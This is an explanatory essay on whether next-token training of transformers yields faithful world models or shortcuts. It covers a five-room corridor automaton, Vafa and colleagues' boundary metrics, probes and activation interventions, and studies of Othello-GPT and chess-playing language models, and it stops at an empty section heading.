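# When next-token training yields a faithful world model and when it yields shortcuts

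## What a world model is and why accurate prediction does not prove one

A world model is an account of a system, such as a board game, a street map or a set of orbiting planets, that a trained neural network carries in its internal activity or implies through its outputs. It covers the states the system can be in and how one state leads to the next. Most of the interest comes from language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers first train to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers disagree about what this training produces. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes two views. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network which learns to predict the next word accurately is learning a world model. Critics attribute the same success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text.

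It is hard to tell whether a network trained on human text has learned a world model, because nobody can write down the true system behind all that text. It is easier with a network trained on Othello games or routes through a known street map, because researchers can check the network against the game's rules or the map.

### Tokens, states and a corridor of five rooms

A token is one item from a fixed list, such as a word or part of a word in text, a move in a game, or a turn in a taxi ride. Next-token training gives a network the start of a sequence and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that came next. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is that probability, so it doesn't directly measure whether the network represents the board, street or planet behind the sequence.

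The network is usually a transformer, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of such networks, describes two operations in each layer. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to a running vector, and the last vector in the stack yields a probability for every possible next token. The vectors in between are the network's activations, which are the place to look for a world model if the network has one.

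A walker moves through a corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The walker starts in room 1, and each step is a token, L or R. L is invalid in room 1 and R is invalid in room 5. This is a finite automaton, meaning it has finitely many states, and in each state a token either leads to exactly one next state or is invalid. The state is the walker's current room, because the room determines everything that can happen next. The histories R and RRL both end in room 2, so the same walks can follow either one.

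A network trained on such walks is given strings like RRLRLL but never a room number. It might learn to track the five rooms, which would be a faithful world model. Or it might learn a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the training data without following the true states. An extreme shortcut is to always predict the opposite of the last step. The rule ignores which room the walker is in, yet its top prediction is always legal because the walker can return to the room it just left.

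Real shortcuts can be just as crude. Mitchell recalls a classifier that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers were more common beside malignant lesions in its training set. A system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. In both cases the learned rule stopped working on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

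Training data can also be consistent with both a shortcut and the true structure. Suppose every walk in the training set ran straight from room 1 to room 5. These would be curated data, meaning sequences made by agents with a purpose, like expert games or shortest routes. They would fit the rule "always go right" as well as they fit the corridor. Which rule the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when the data leave several possible. The essay *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* makes the same point about video generators. Two of them can reach the same minimal training loss even though one extracts physical regularities and the other memorises patterns.

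"World model" has several meanings, which causes misunderstandings. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, it usually means a component that forms a compact representation of the environment and predicts how the environment will change, as the survey *World Models* (2026) defines it. Engineers often build that component deliberately, so they know it exists. Cognitive scientists speak of mental models, and makers of video generators apply the term to next-frame prediction. Mitchell also cites a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer, from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork solar system) to a full simulator. For a next-token predictor, the relevant question is whether anything in the network or its outputs matches the true states and the true transitions between them.

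### Exact prediction and nearly exact prediction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines when a model recovers a world that is a finite automaton. $W(q)$ is the set of all continuations, of any length, that are valid from state $q$. $M(s)$ is the set of continuations in which the model gives every token a probability above zero, starting from history $s$. The model recovers the automaton if $M(s) = W(q)$ for every state $q$ and every history $s$ that leads to $q$.

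They then prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every valid history it gives positive probability to every legal token and zero to every illegal one. Recovery implies exact prediction because a single token is a continuation of length one. Conversely, a longer continuation is valid exactly when each of its tokens is legal at the point where it appears. An exact predictor therefore gives positive probability to every token in a valid continuation and zero to the first illegal token in an invalid one, so it allows the same continuations as the automaton. The theorem concerns only which tokens are possible, so a model could get every frequency wrong and still recover the automaton.

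A next-token accuracy of 99.9% does not show that a model is close to having a world model. A common test checks only whether the model's top prediction is legal, and the turn-back rule passes it perfectly while giving zero probability to half the legal moves in the middle rooms. A high score can mislead even when the test looks at every token, and Vafa and colleagues show why with a game they call cumulative Connect-4.

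Two players take turns dropping a disk into any column that still has space on a board with 7 columns and $n$ rows. They play until the board is full, even if someone makes four in a row. Each token is the column number of a move. A move is legal if its column has space, so the state is seven counts, one for the disks in each column. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the previous moves, contains no information about the board.

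Each count runs from 0 to $n$, which makes $(n+1)^7$ states. In $n^7$ of them no column is full, and there the model cannot go wrong. The share of such states is

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7 .$$

The share of states in which no column is full is 34% at the ordinary height of 6 rows, 93% at 100 rows, and 99.3% at 1,000 rows. These figures understate how often the model's moves are legal, because a board with one full column still has space in the other six. Over all states at 1,000 rows, a randomly chosen column is legal 1,000 times in 1,001. The score approaches 100% as the board gets taller, even though the model stays the same and contains no information about the board.

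The score is so generous because nearly all the states have the same legal next tokens. The corridor is a milder case. L and R are both legal in rooms 2, 3 and 4, so a test of legal next tokens sorts the five rooms into only three groups: room 1, the middle rooms, and room 5. This grouping is called the next-token partition. A model can confuse states within a group and still get the legal next tokens right at that step.

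### Telling states apart by their continuations

The consequences appear later in the sequence. Rooms 2 and 3 allow the same single steps, but LL is valid from room 3 and runs into the wall from room 2. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that in the smallest automaton for a given set of sequences, any two distinct states differ in at least one continuation, which is valid from one and invalid from the other. If no continuation separated them, a smaller automaton could treat them as one state. The separating continuation can be long. In cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, the shortest sequence that separates the empty board from a board with one disk in column 1 is 1,000 disks dropped into column 1.

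Vafa and colleagues turn this into two definitions. The Myhill–Nerode interior of a pair of states is the set of continuations valid from both. The boundary is the set of continuations that separate the pair for the first time:

$$B_W(q_1,q_2)=\{x \in W(q_1)\setminus W(q_2) : \text{every shorter opening of } x \text{ is valid from both}\}.$$

The order of the two states matters because the boundary contains the continuations that the first state allows and the second forbids. For room 3 against room 2, with continuations of up to five steps, the boundary contains LL, RLLL and LRLL. LLR also separates the rooms, but it is excluded because its first two steps, LL, already do so. When the interior is large, a next-token test almost always samples from it. Finding out whether a model separates two states requires testing it on the boundary.

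The model has a boundary of its own. Take two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ and replace $W$ by $M$ in the definition: $B_M(s_1,s_2)$ holds the shortest continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Two fractions compare the boundaries. Boundary recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model also treats as separating:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B_W(q_1,q_2)\cap (M(s_1)\setminus M(s_2))|}{|B_W(q_1,q_2)|}.$$

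Boundary precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that really do separate the states:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|B_M(s_1,s_2)\cap (W(q_1)\setminus W(q_2))|}{|B_M(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

Suppose a model is given the histories RR, which ends in room 3, and R, which ends in room 2. It correctly distinguishes them on the continuation LL but treats them alike on RLLL and LRLL, so its recall is one third. If its own boundary is LL and RRR, its precision is one half, because three steps right from room 3 leave the corridor.

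Distinction recall and distinction precision are averages of these fractions over pairs of histories that lead to different states. Compression precision uses pairs that lead to the same state. Such pairs have no true boundary, so recall is undefined and any continuation in the model's boundary is a mistake. A pair therefore scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

The two shortcuts so far fail in opposite ways, so detecting both requires both compression precision and distinction recall. The uniform Connect-4 model treats all histories alike, so its compression precision is perfect and its distinction recall is zero. The turn-back rule predicts only L after R and only R after RRL, although both histories end in room 2, so its compression precision on that pair is zero.

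### How much the metrics can bear

Nobody can enumerate every continuation of a real model, so Vafa and colleagues sample them. To test compression on street maps, they take a pair of histories, draw 30 continuations from the model after one, and check whether each is also acceptable after the other. The pair fails if any continuation is not. Since 30 samples can miss a violation, the reported score is an upper bound. To test distinction, they build the true boundary from five-token continuations. The length of the continuations can change the score substantially. The same taxi-route model scored 100% on compression with single-token continuations and about 50% with full ones.

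A second adjustment, replacing "above zero" with "above a threshold", is more problematic. It is needed because trained networks give every token some probability, however tiny. The paper sets the threshold at 1%, though it also tries other thresholds and other rules for acceptance. A token at 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other then counts as a full violation, though the predictions barely differ. Curated data creates a further problem. A network that had perfectly learned the habits of expert players would give a legal blunder far less than 1%, and distinction recall would count this as a failure to understand the rules. This objection seems to apply less to compression, since an expert's choice should depend on the position and hardly at all on how the game got there.

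A more direct test uses detours. In a rollout, each prediction becomes input for the next. The researcher replaces one prediction with a valid but unexpected move, then checks whether the rest of the rollout stays legal. Detours need no boundaries, and they show how an incoherent world model would affect performance in use. They also push the network into sequences unlike its training data, so a failure may reflect the unfamiliar sequence as well as a missing world model.

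### Looking inside: what a probe shows

All of these tests examine only outputs, which some researchers think is the wrong place to look. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. By the behavioural definition, this program has recovered the game. The researchers find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game, and their definition instead requires a simple function that maps the network's activations to a simplified state of the world. Their objection is strongest for tiny worlds. No table could hold every game of chess, so correct behaviour on a wide range of unseen games is decent evidence of something better than a table. But their underlying concern, whether good performance could carry over to new conditions, is fair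 for larger worlds too.

The standard tool for examining a network's activations is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a property from them. For the corridor, a researcher would run the network on many walks, record the activation vector $h$ and the true room after each step, and fit a linear probe that predicts the room from $Ah+b$, where $A$ and $b$ are learned. If the probe predicts well on walks it was not fitted to, the room can be decoded from the activations.

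A probe can recover the state from a network's activations even if the network has no world model. The probe may have learned to compute the state itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check due to Hewitt and Liang, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and subtract that accuracy from the real one. Linear probes tend to do well on this check and more complex ones badly. The state may also have been easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could read it directly from the data. The corridor fails this condition. The room number is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is a linear function of the raw tokens, so a linear probe that finds the room does not show that the network computed anything. Li and colleagues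 also call a world model "emergent" only if it cannot be read just as simply from the network's output.

Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information it found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image networks trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions that showed the objects, but swapping the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swaps at those positions changed the answer even though probes recovered little. A failed probe is therefore also weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

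### What an intervention adds

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers change it and watch the output. In the corridor, one would take a network that has just processed RR, shift its activations from the pattern for room 3 to the pattern for room 1, and see whether the probability of L drops. If it does, the network's output depends on that pattern in the way a room should matter. The edited vector can also come from a run on a different input, a technique called activation patching. Or the experimenter can delete the information. If a probe reads a yes-or-no property along a direction $w$, then

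$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

removes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and leaves the rest alone.

If the output changes after such a deletion, that is evidence that the network uses the deleted information. An unchanged output proves little, as Barez and colleagues stress, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another path. Deletion can also leave some of the information behind or damage other information that lies in the same direction.

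*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes several ways that successful interventions can mislead. Patching can work by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, though researchers dispute how often this happens. Edited activations often differ from any that the network would produce by itself. And a flexible enough map between network and hypothesis can align any network with any algorithm, so finding a world model this way would not be evidence that the network has one. Simple maps therefore matter as much for interventions as for probes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends showing that patching restores the behaviour, that deletion destroys it, and that the effect carries over to examples not used to find it, rather than relying on a single result.

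A successful intervention may explain only part of what a network does. Li and colleagues distinguish a causal world model, which determines some aspect of the output, from a causally complete one, which determines all of it. A network could use an accurate representation of the board for most moves and crude heuristics for the rest. It could also represent a map accurately but misidentify the current position on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this happened in the taxi-route model that failed half of its compression tests. They found an accurate street map in its activations and trace the failures to moments when the network activated the wrong position on that map.

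## Othello: a board inside a move predictor

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs. Lines can run in any of eight directions, so one move may change squares all over the board, and a disc may change colour many times during a game.

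*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for building games like Othello, splits each game into a starting board, an update rule that turns a board and a move into the next board, and a validation rule that gives the legal moves on a board. A list of moves such as D3, C5, F6 includes none of these, so a network that learns Othello from such lists has to infer the equivalent of all three.

### A network that sees only moves

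Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Before training, the tokens' vectors are random and don't encode that C4 is next to B4.

The championship version of the network learned from about 112,000 tournament games, and the synthetic version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. If a random player chooses evenly among $K$ legal moves, a network minimizes its loss by giving each of them a probability of $1/K$ and every other move zero. Training on random games therefore comes close to teaching the network directly which moves are legal. To predict tournament games well, a network must also learn which moves experts prefer.

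On games held out from training, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the model trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the model trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorised games can't explain the synthetic result. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, excluding every game that opened with C5. Black has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate rose only to 0.02%. Some boards from the missing games can still arise through other openings, but the network's input consists only of moves, and the missing games' move sequences were not in its training data.

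### Reading the board and editing it

A legal top prediction is weak evidence that the model represents the board, as the turn-back rule in the corridor showed. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Always guessing "empty" gives a baseline error rate of 47%.

Linear probes did badly. Their error on the synthetic network never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did far better. Their lowest error across layers was 1.7% on the synthetic network, or about one wrong square per board, and 9.4% on the championship network, or six wrong squares. Their error on the untrained network was 25%.

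A more powerful probe may have computed the board itself, a concern from the previous section that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats for Othello. The untrained network is a useful control because it also carries information about the moves, and the probe could not turn that information into a board. But the control doesn't rule this out, because training might have put the moves into a form that is easier for the probe to use without the network fully computing the board.

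The intervention is better evidence. Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour there. If $x$ is the activation vector, $p(x)$ the probe's reading and $B'$ the desired board, each small step is

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the reading and $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They started at the fourth layer and repeated the edit at every later one, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

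Then they compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors, because the original and edited boards allow different moves. The edit reduced the average to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

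The result on impossible boards is more impressive. No sequence of moves leads to those boards, so the network cannot have learned their legal moves as responses to familiar sequences. At least the part of the network that computes legal moves from a board seems to work on boards in general.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that changing the labels was enough for a linear probe to read the board. Instead of labelling discs black or white, they labelled them "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. The probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% on the same synthetic network.

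It is easy to see why the old labels failed. For an occupied square, let $c$ be $+1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The network's code is $r = ct$, which is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe must compute

$$c = rt.$$

A linear probe can add multiples of $r$ and $t$, but it can't multiply them. It can still tell empty squares from occupied ones, but it has to guess the color of each disc. Since 47% of squares are occupied, guessing by coin flip would give an error of 23.5%, close to what Li and colleagues measured. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so the earlier probe did part of the computation itself, but only the small part needed to account for whose turn it was.

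"Mine" and "yours" also suit the game better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players, so the network needs to learn it only once. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that fetch information from other positions, and some of the network's heads fetch it only from every second move, meaning the moves of one player.

The new code made the intervention simpler too. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations at each layer:

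$$x' = x+\alpha v_{\text{mine}}.$$

Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than with the earlier method. Erasing a disc by adding the vector for "empty" cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Such a simple edit is also unlikely to produce the false matches that flexible maps can.

The model also seems to have only one such code. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) deleted the directions their probe used and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than chance.

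We can infer little about what the network has learned from whether it tracks empty squares, because whether a square is empty follows directly from whether its token has appeared. By the standard of the previous section, only the colours can count as learned, because they depend on every flip so far and no linear function of the moves gives them.

Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could read which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction from the activations changed the predicted moves roughly as it should, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. But the network can't apply the update rule one move after another, because that would take up to 60 sequential steps and it has eight layers.

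The board doesn't explain every prediction either. From about move 30, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. This happened more often towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues therefore suspect that the network has several ways to find legal moves, including using the board.

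### Squares the next move does not need

Many squares have no effect on which moves are legal now. A network could ignore them and still predict a legal next move, so it is a little surprising that probes can read the whole board.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by separating the training signal into three parts:

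- The loss on the next move rewards information that helps at once.
- Later positions can look back at this one through attention, so their losses reward information stored here for later use. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching.
- The network applies the same parameters at every position, so machinery that it learns where a square matters also runs where the square doesn't.

Researchers trained their own network on random Othello games, then repeated the run with the same random seed to track how much the direct part, pre-caching and shared parameters each contributed to each square's representation. For squares that affect the next legal moves, the 95% interval for the direct part was 2.85 to 12.38, in arbitrary units. For the other squares it was −4.69 to 2.74, which is consistent with no contribution. The representation of these other squares came mostly from the shared parameters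 (2.93 to 9.91), with a little from pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05). The total contribution was lower for these squares than for those that affect the next legal moves, and probes read them less accurately.

So next-token training also teaches the network about the rest of the board, but less well. Rofin and colleagues suggest that this is why other researchers have found Othello models fragile when different boards share the same legal moves. The same weakness appears in Othello models fine-tuned on new tasks. In the terms of the previous section, the training signal is stronger for telling apart the groups of the next-token partition than for telling apart boards within a group.

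### How many layers a board needs

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks on over 20 million random games. The networks had one to eight layers, with either one or eight attention heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, played legal moves about 95% of the time, and most of the larger ones exceeded 99%.

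Linear probes could read "mine" and "yours" in all of these networks. Their accuracy depended on the layer and hardly on the size of the network. At the first layer it was roughly 91% in both a one-layer and an eight-layer network, and by the sixth layer of the largest network it was 99.5%. An accuracy of 91% means about six wrong squares per board. If those squares are all occupied, the probe has the wrong owner for one disc in five.

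To test whether the networks used these boards, Hazineh and colleagues took a position with two possible next moves. They ran the network on the second move and edited one layer so that the probe read the board as it would be after the first. They then checked whether the network's scores for the following move became more like its scores after the first move. In the eight-layer network, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. A four-layer network with one head behaved similarly. The edit had no such effect in the one-layer network, whose predictions did not depend on the board even though the probe could read it.

 

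The edit may have failed in the one-layer network simply because it came too late. Only a linear map from activations to move scores follows the last layer, and legality is not a linear function of the board, so an edit there can't change the moves in the right way even if the network relies on a board elsewhere. Edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network also failed, although its board is almost perfect there. Li and colleagues found the same limit when they edited only the deepest layers. The one-layer network still shows that 95% legal play is possible without a finished board for later layers to use.

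### A bag of local rules

None of this explains how the larger networks compute the board or get from the board to the moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked inside the synthetic network and found a messier method than a compact procedure like the one in a rulebook.

One neuron in an early layer activates when A4 was the last move and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a move at A4 may well have flipped the discs beside it. But the neuron also activates when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Across many games, the network's classification of a square moved back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules contributed to it.

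The step from board to moves looks more orderly. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 board patterns that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. In one such pattern, an empty square is followed by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own. In layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0), they found neurons that each fire for a small group of patterns that make the same move legal. These neurons covered 75% of the patterns almost perfectly, and 91% under looser criteria.

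Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. Corners are almost never legal early in a random game, so the move number helps the model predict legal moves without tracking the board.

Lin and colleagues suspect that the whole network is a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

In November 2025, Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced rule-like neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they deleted those neurons.

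Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for individual patterns, such as a particular diagonal, and measured how the probability of the move changed. Outside the central 16 squares, it fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that diagonal made the move legal, and in 0.76% of the positions where a different line did. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but switching them off usually didn't reduce the move's probability that far. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms that their method misses. One candidate is a set of circuits, described by Jim Maar in 2025, that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't fit the format of local rules.

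### Can local rules be a world model?

Much of the evidence suggests that they fall short. A rule such as the one for A4 is usually but not always right, and how often it is right depends on the games in the training set. The move-number neurons are plain shortcuts. The network seems to learn similar patterns separately for each part of the board, with no sign of a general rule about lines. It has 25 million parameters and still makes mistakes that a short program would never make. In their 2025 paper on definitions, Li and colleagues use Othello-GPT as an example of a network that has a world model and also relies on brittle heuristics.

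Commenters on the heuristics post replied that any fast parallel computation looks like a list of simple rules when its parts are examined separately. One compared the network to a circuit that adds two numbers, in which each part performs a trivial operation on a few bits and no part looks like an algorithm for addition. The commenter suggested checking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If it could, the list would be an algorithm laid out in parallel.

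Another comment is that a transformer may not be able to do much better than apply rules that are probably right and correct the results later. To work out which discs the thirtieth move flips, it needs the board after the twenty-ninth. But it finishes computing that board only in its later layers, which the early layers at the next position cannot read, so those early layers have to work with a half-finished board.

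The two sides are partly describing different halves of the network. Othello's validation rule is a list of local patterns, because a move is legal if at least one of the eight lines from its square has the right discs on it. A network with a neuron for every pattern therefore implements the full rule, which takes many neurons but isn't a shortcut. These neurons also depend on the network representing a board. Singh and colleagues' trees split on which squares are mine, yours or empty, and trees given the network's internal board worked about as well as trees given the real one. The network uses its board through local rules of this kind, so they aren't an alternative to it.

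The objection is stronger against the update rule, where the individual heuristics are approximate. But the definition of a faithful model doesn't require a compact mechanism. The network has recovered the game if the heuristics' errors cancel on every legal history, not just on games like those it was trained on. Unusual games can help test this.

### Random games and tournament games

Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on both original networks. The synthetic network passed the compression test on 98% of pairs of games that had reached the same board. Its distinction precision was 0.99 and its distinction recall was 1.00. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall.

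Distinction recall is unfair to a network trained on experts, as the previous section explained, but detours avoid this problem. Vafa and colleagues forced them at a fixed rate per move, using either a random legal move or the legal move that the network ranked lowest. They then counted the games in which all of the network's own moves were legal:

| Network | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
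|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic | lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Championship | random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship | lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Random detours left 66% of the championship network's games legal, but that figure overstates its robustness. At a detour rate of 1% per move, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour, and the network plays those correctly. Only about a quarter of the games with at least one detour stayed legal, so a single odd move was usually enough to cause an illegal one later.

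The network's perfect score without detours is weak evidence of a faithful world model, because a network that always plays the moves it ranks highest stays in positions similar to those it was trained on. In real tournament games, an error rate of 5.17% is about three illegal predictions per game.

For the synthetic network, the detours are good evidence that its heuristics together closely approximate the real game. Even when half the moves were the ones it ranked least likely, 97% of games stayed legal. But it was trained on random games, which already contain many odd moves, so the detours took it less far from its training data than they took the championship network.

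A probe gets more than 90% of the board squares right in the championship network, but that accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses the board to work out which moves are legal. Li and colleagues edited the squares one at a time to see which ones affected the network's predictions, and many of those that did had nothing to do with legality. In the synthetic network, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. This difference makes sense if the championship network learned what experts would do and the synthetic network learned what is allowed.

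The synthetic network also had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from, so random play may not fully explain the difference. The later section on training data covers why a network may learn more from random games.

### The same game in seven model families

Nearly all of these results come from small networks modelled on GPT-2. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven families of language model: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest had about 7 billion parameters. They used both original data sets, trained on subsets of different sizes, and compared models pretrained on ordinary text with models trained from scratch.

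Every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time with the full synthetic data, compared with 3.3% to 13.7% of the time with the full championship data. Earlier training on text didn't help much and often hurt. For example, it raised BART's error on championship games from 4.7% to 13.7%.

The amount of data made a large difference. These are the error rates for GPT-2 without earlier training on text:

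| Training games | Synthetic | Championship |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| 20,000 | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| about 112,000 (all championship games) | – | 5.6% |
| 200,000 | 13.6% | – |
| 2 million | 10.4% | – |
| all synthetic games | below 0.1% | – |

At 20,000 games, the network trained on tournament play had the lower error. This doesn't show that it had learned the rules better, because each network was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, and expert games are more predictable. The original championship network also had a fairly low error, yet a single detour was enough to make it fail.

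Yuan and Søgaard also tested the models on two moves in a row. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% with the full synthetic data, and to between 21.9% and 37.2% with the championship data. They take this as a sign that the models struggle to plan ahead. That explanation is hard to accept for the synthetic models, because a legal move leads to a position like any other in a random game. A model that errs less than once in a thousand moves should therefore manage two in a row almost every time, and Vafa and colleagues' synthetic network completed whole games. The higher error rates may reflect how the two-move test was run more than how well the models learned Othello.

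Yuan and Søgaard studied the models' representations by comparing the models with one another instead of using probes. They learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how similar the mapped activations were to the second model's. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs they tested. They also found that the tile whose vector was closest to the predicted move's vector was often next to it on the board.

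This similarity looks like weaker evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it much stronger. Two models can resemble each other without either resembling the board, and their final-layer activations may be similar only because they are about to predict similar moves. The comparison also used versions trained on only 20,000 games, whose top predictions on synthetic games were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. High similarity between models that break the rules so often can't show that they share a faithful board. Yuan and Søgaard extended the legal-move result to larger and more varied models, but they did not edit a board inside any of them to see whether the predicted moves would change to match.

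## Chess: legal moves under adversarial play

The Othello network that failed after a single detour had learned from only about 112,000 tournament games. Researchers can use chess to check whether more human games would have helped, because billions of chess games are available online. Chess is also harder to track than Othello, because a square can hold any of 12 kinds of piece or none, and whether a king may castle depends on moves made long before.

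Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, found a way to test a chess model without a probe. They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 becomes f1b5, and made each square a token. If the model receives a game followed by f1, its next token should be a square that the bishop can reach. A model trained on 200,000 games gave a legal square 97.7% of the time when prompted with the piece that the player actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time when prompted with another movable piece. With 15,000 training games, the figures were 74.0% and 65.5%.

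In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes labelled 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

Karvonen also edited the model's internal representation of the board, by subtracting the vector for a piece that the model was about to move. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. It must have done more than stop the model from moving the piece, because only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board. At least 6.6% were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as moving another piece onto the vacated square.

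By 2024, training on large collections of human games also seemed to give a model an internal board that it used. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess models much more rigorously in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* and came to doubt this.

### Soundness

Let $L(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a history $s$, and $m(s)$ the move that the model plays. The model is sound if

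$$m(s)\in L(s)\quad\text{for every legal history } s \text{ that leaves the game unfinished.}$$

Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovery in Vafa and colleagues' sense, because a sound model may ignore many legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose it partly because of two theoretical results. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every language exactly from examples of valid sequences alone, even if the languages are limited to those that finite automata describe. In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can still eventually generate only valid sequences. Soundness also needs no probability threshold, and a model of expert play can be sound even if it gives blunders almost no probability.

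A model can be sound without having a world model, as the turn-back rule in the corridor shows. So although a single illegal move after a legal history proves that a model hasn't recovered the game, a long run of legal moves is much weaker evidence that it has.

### An opponent that searches for mistakes

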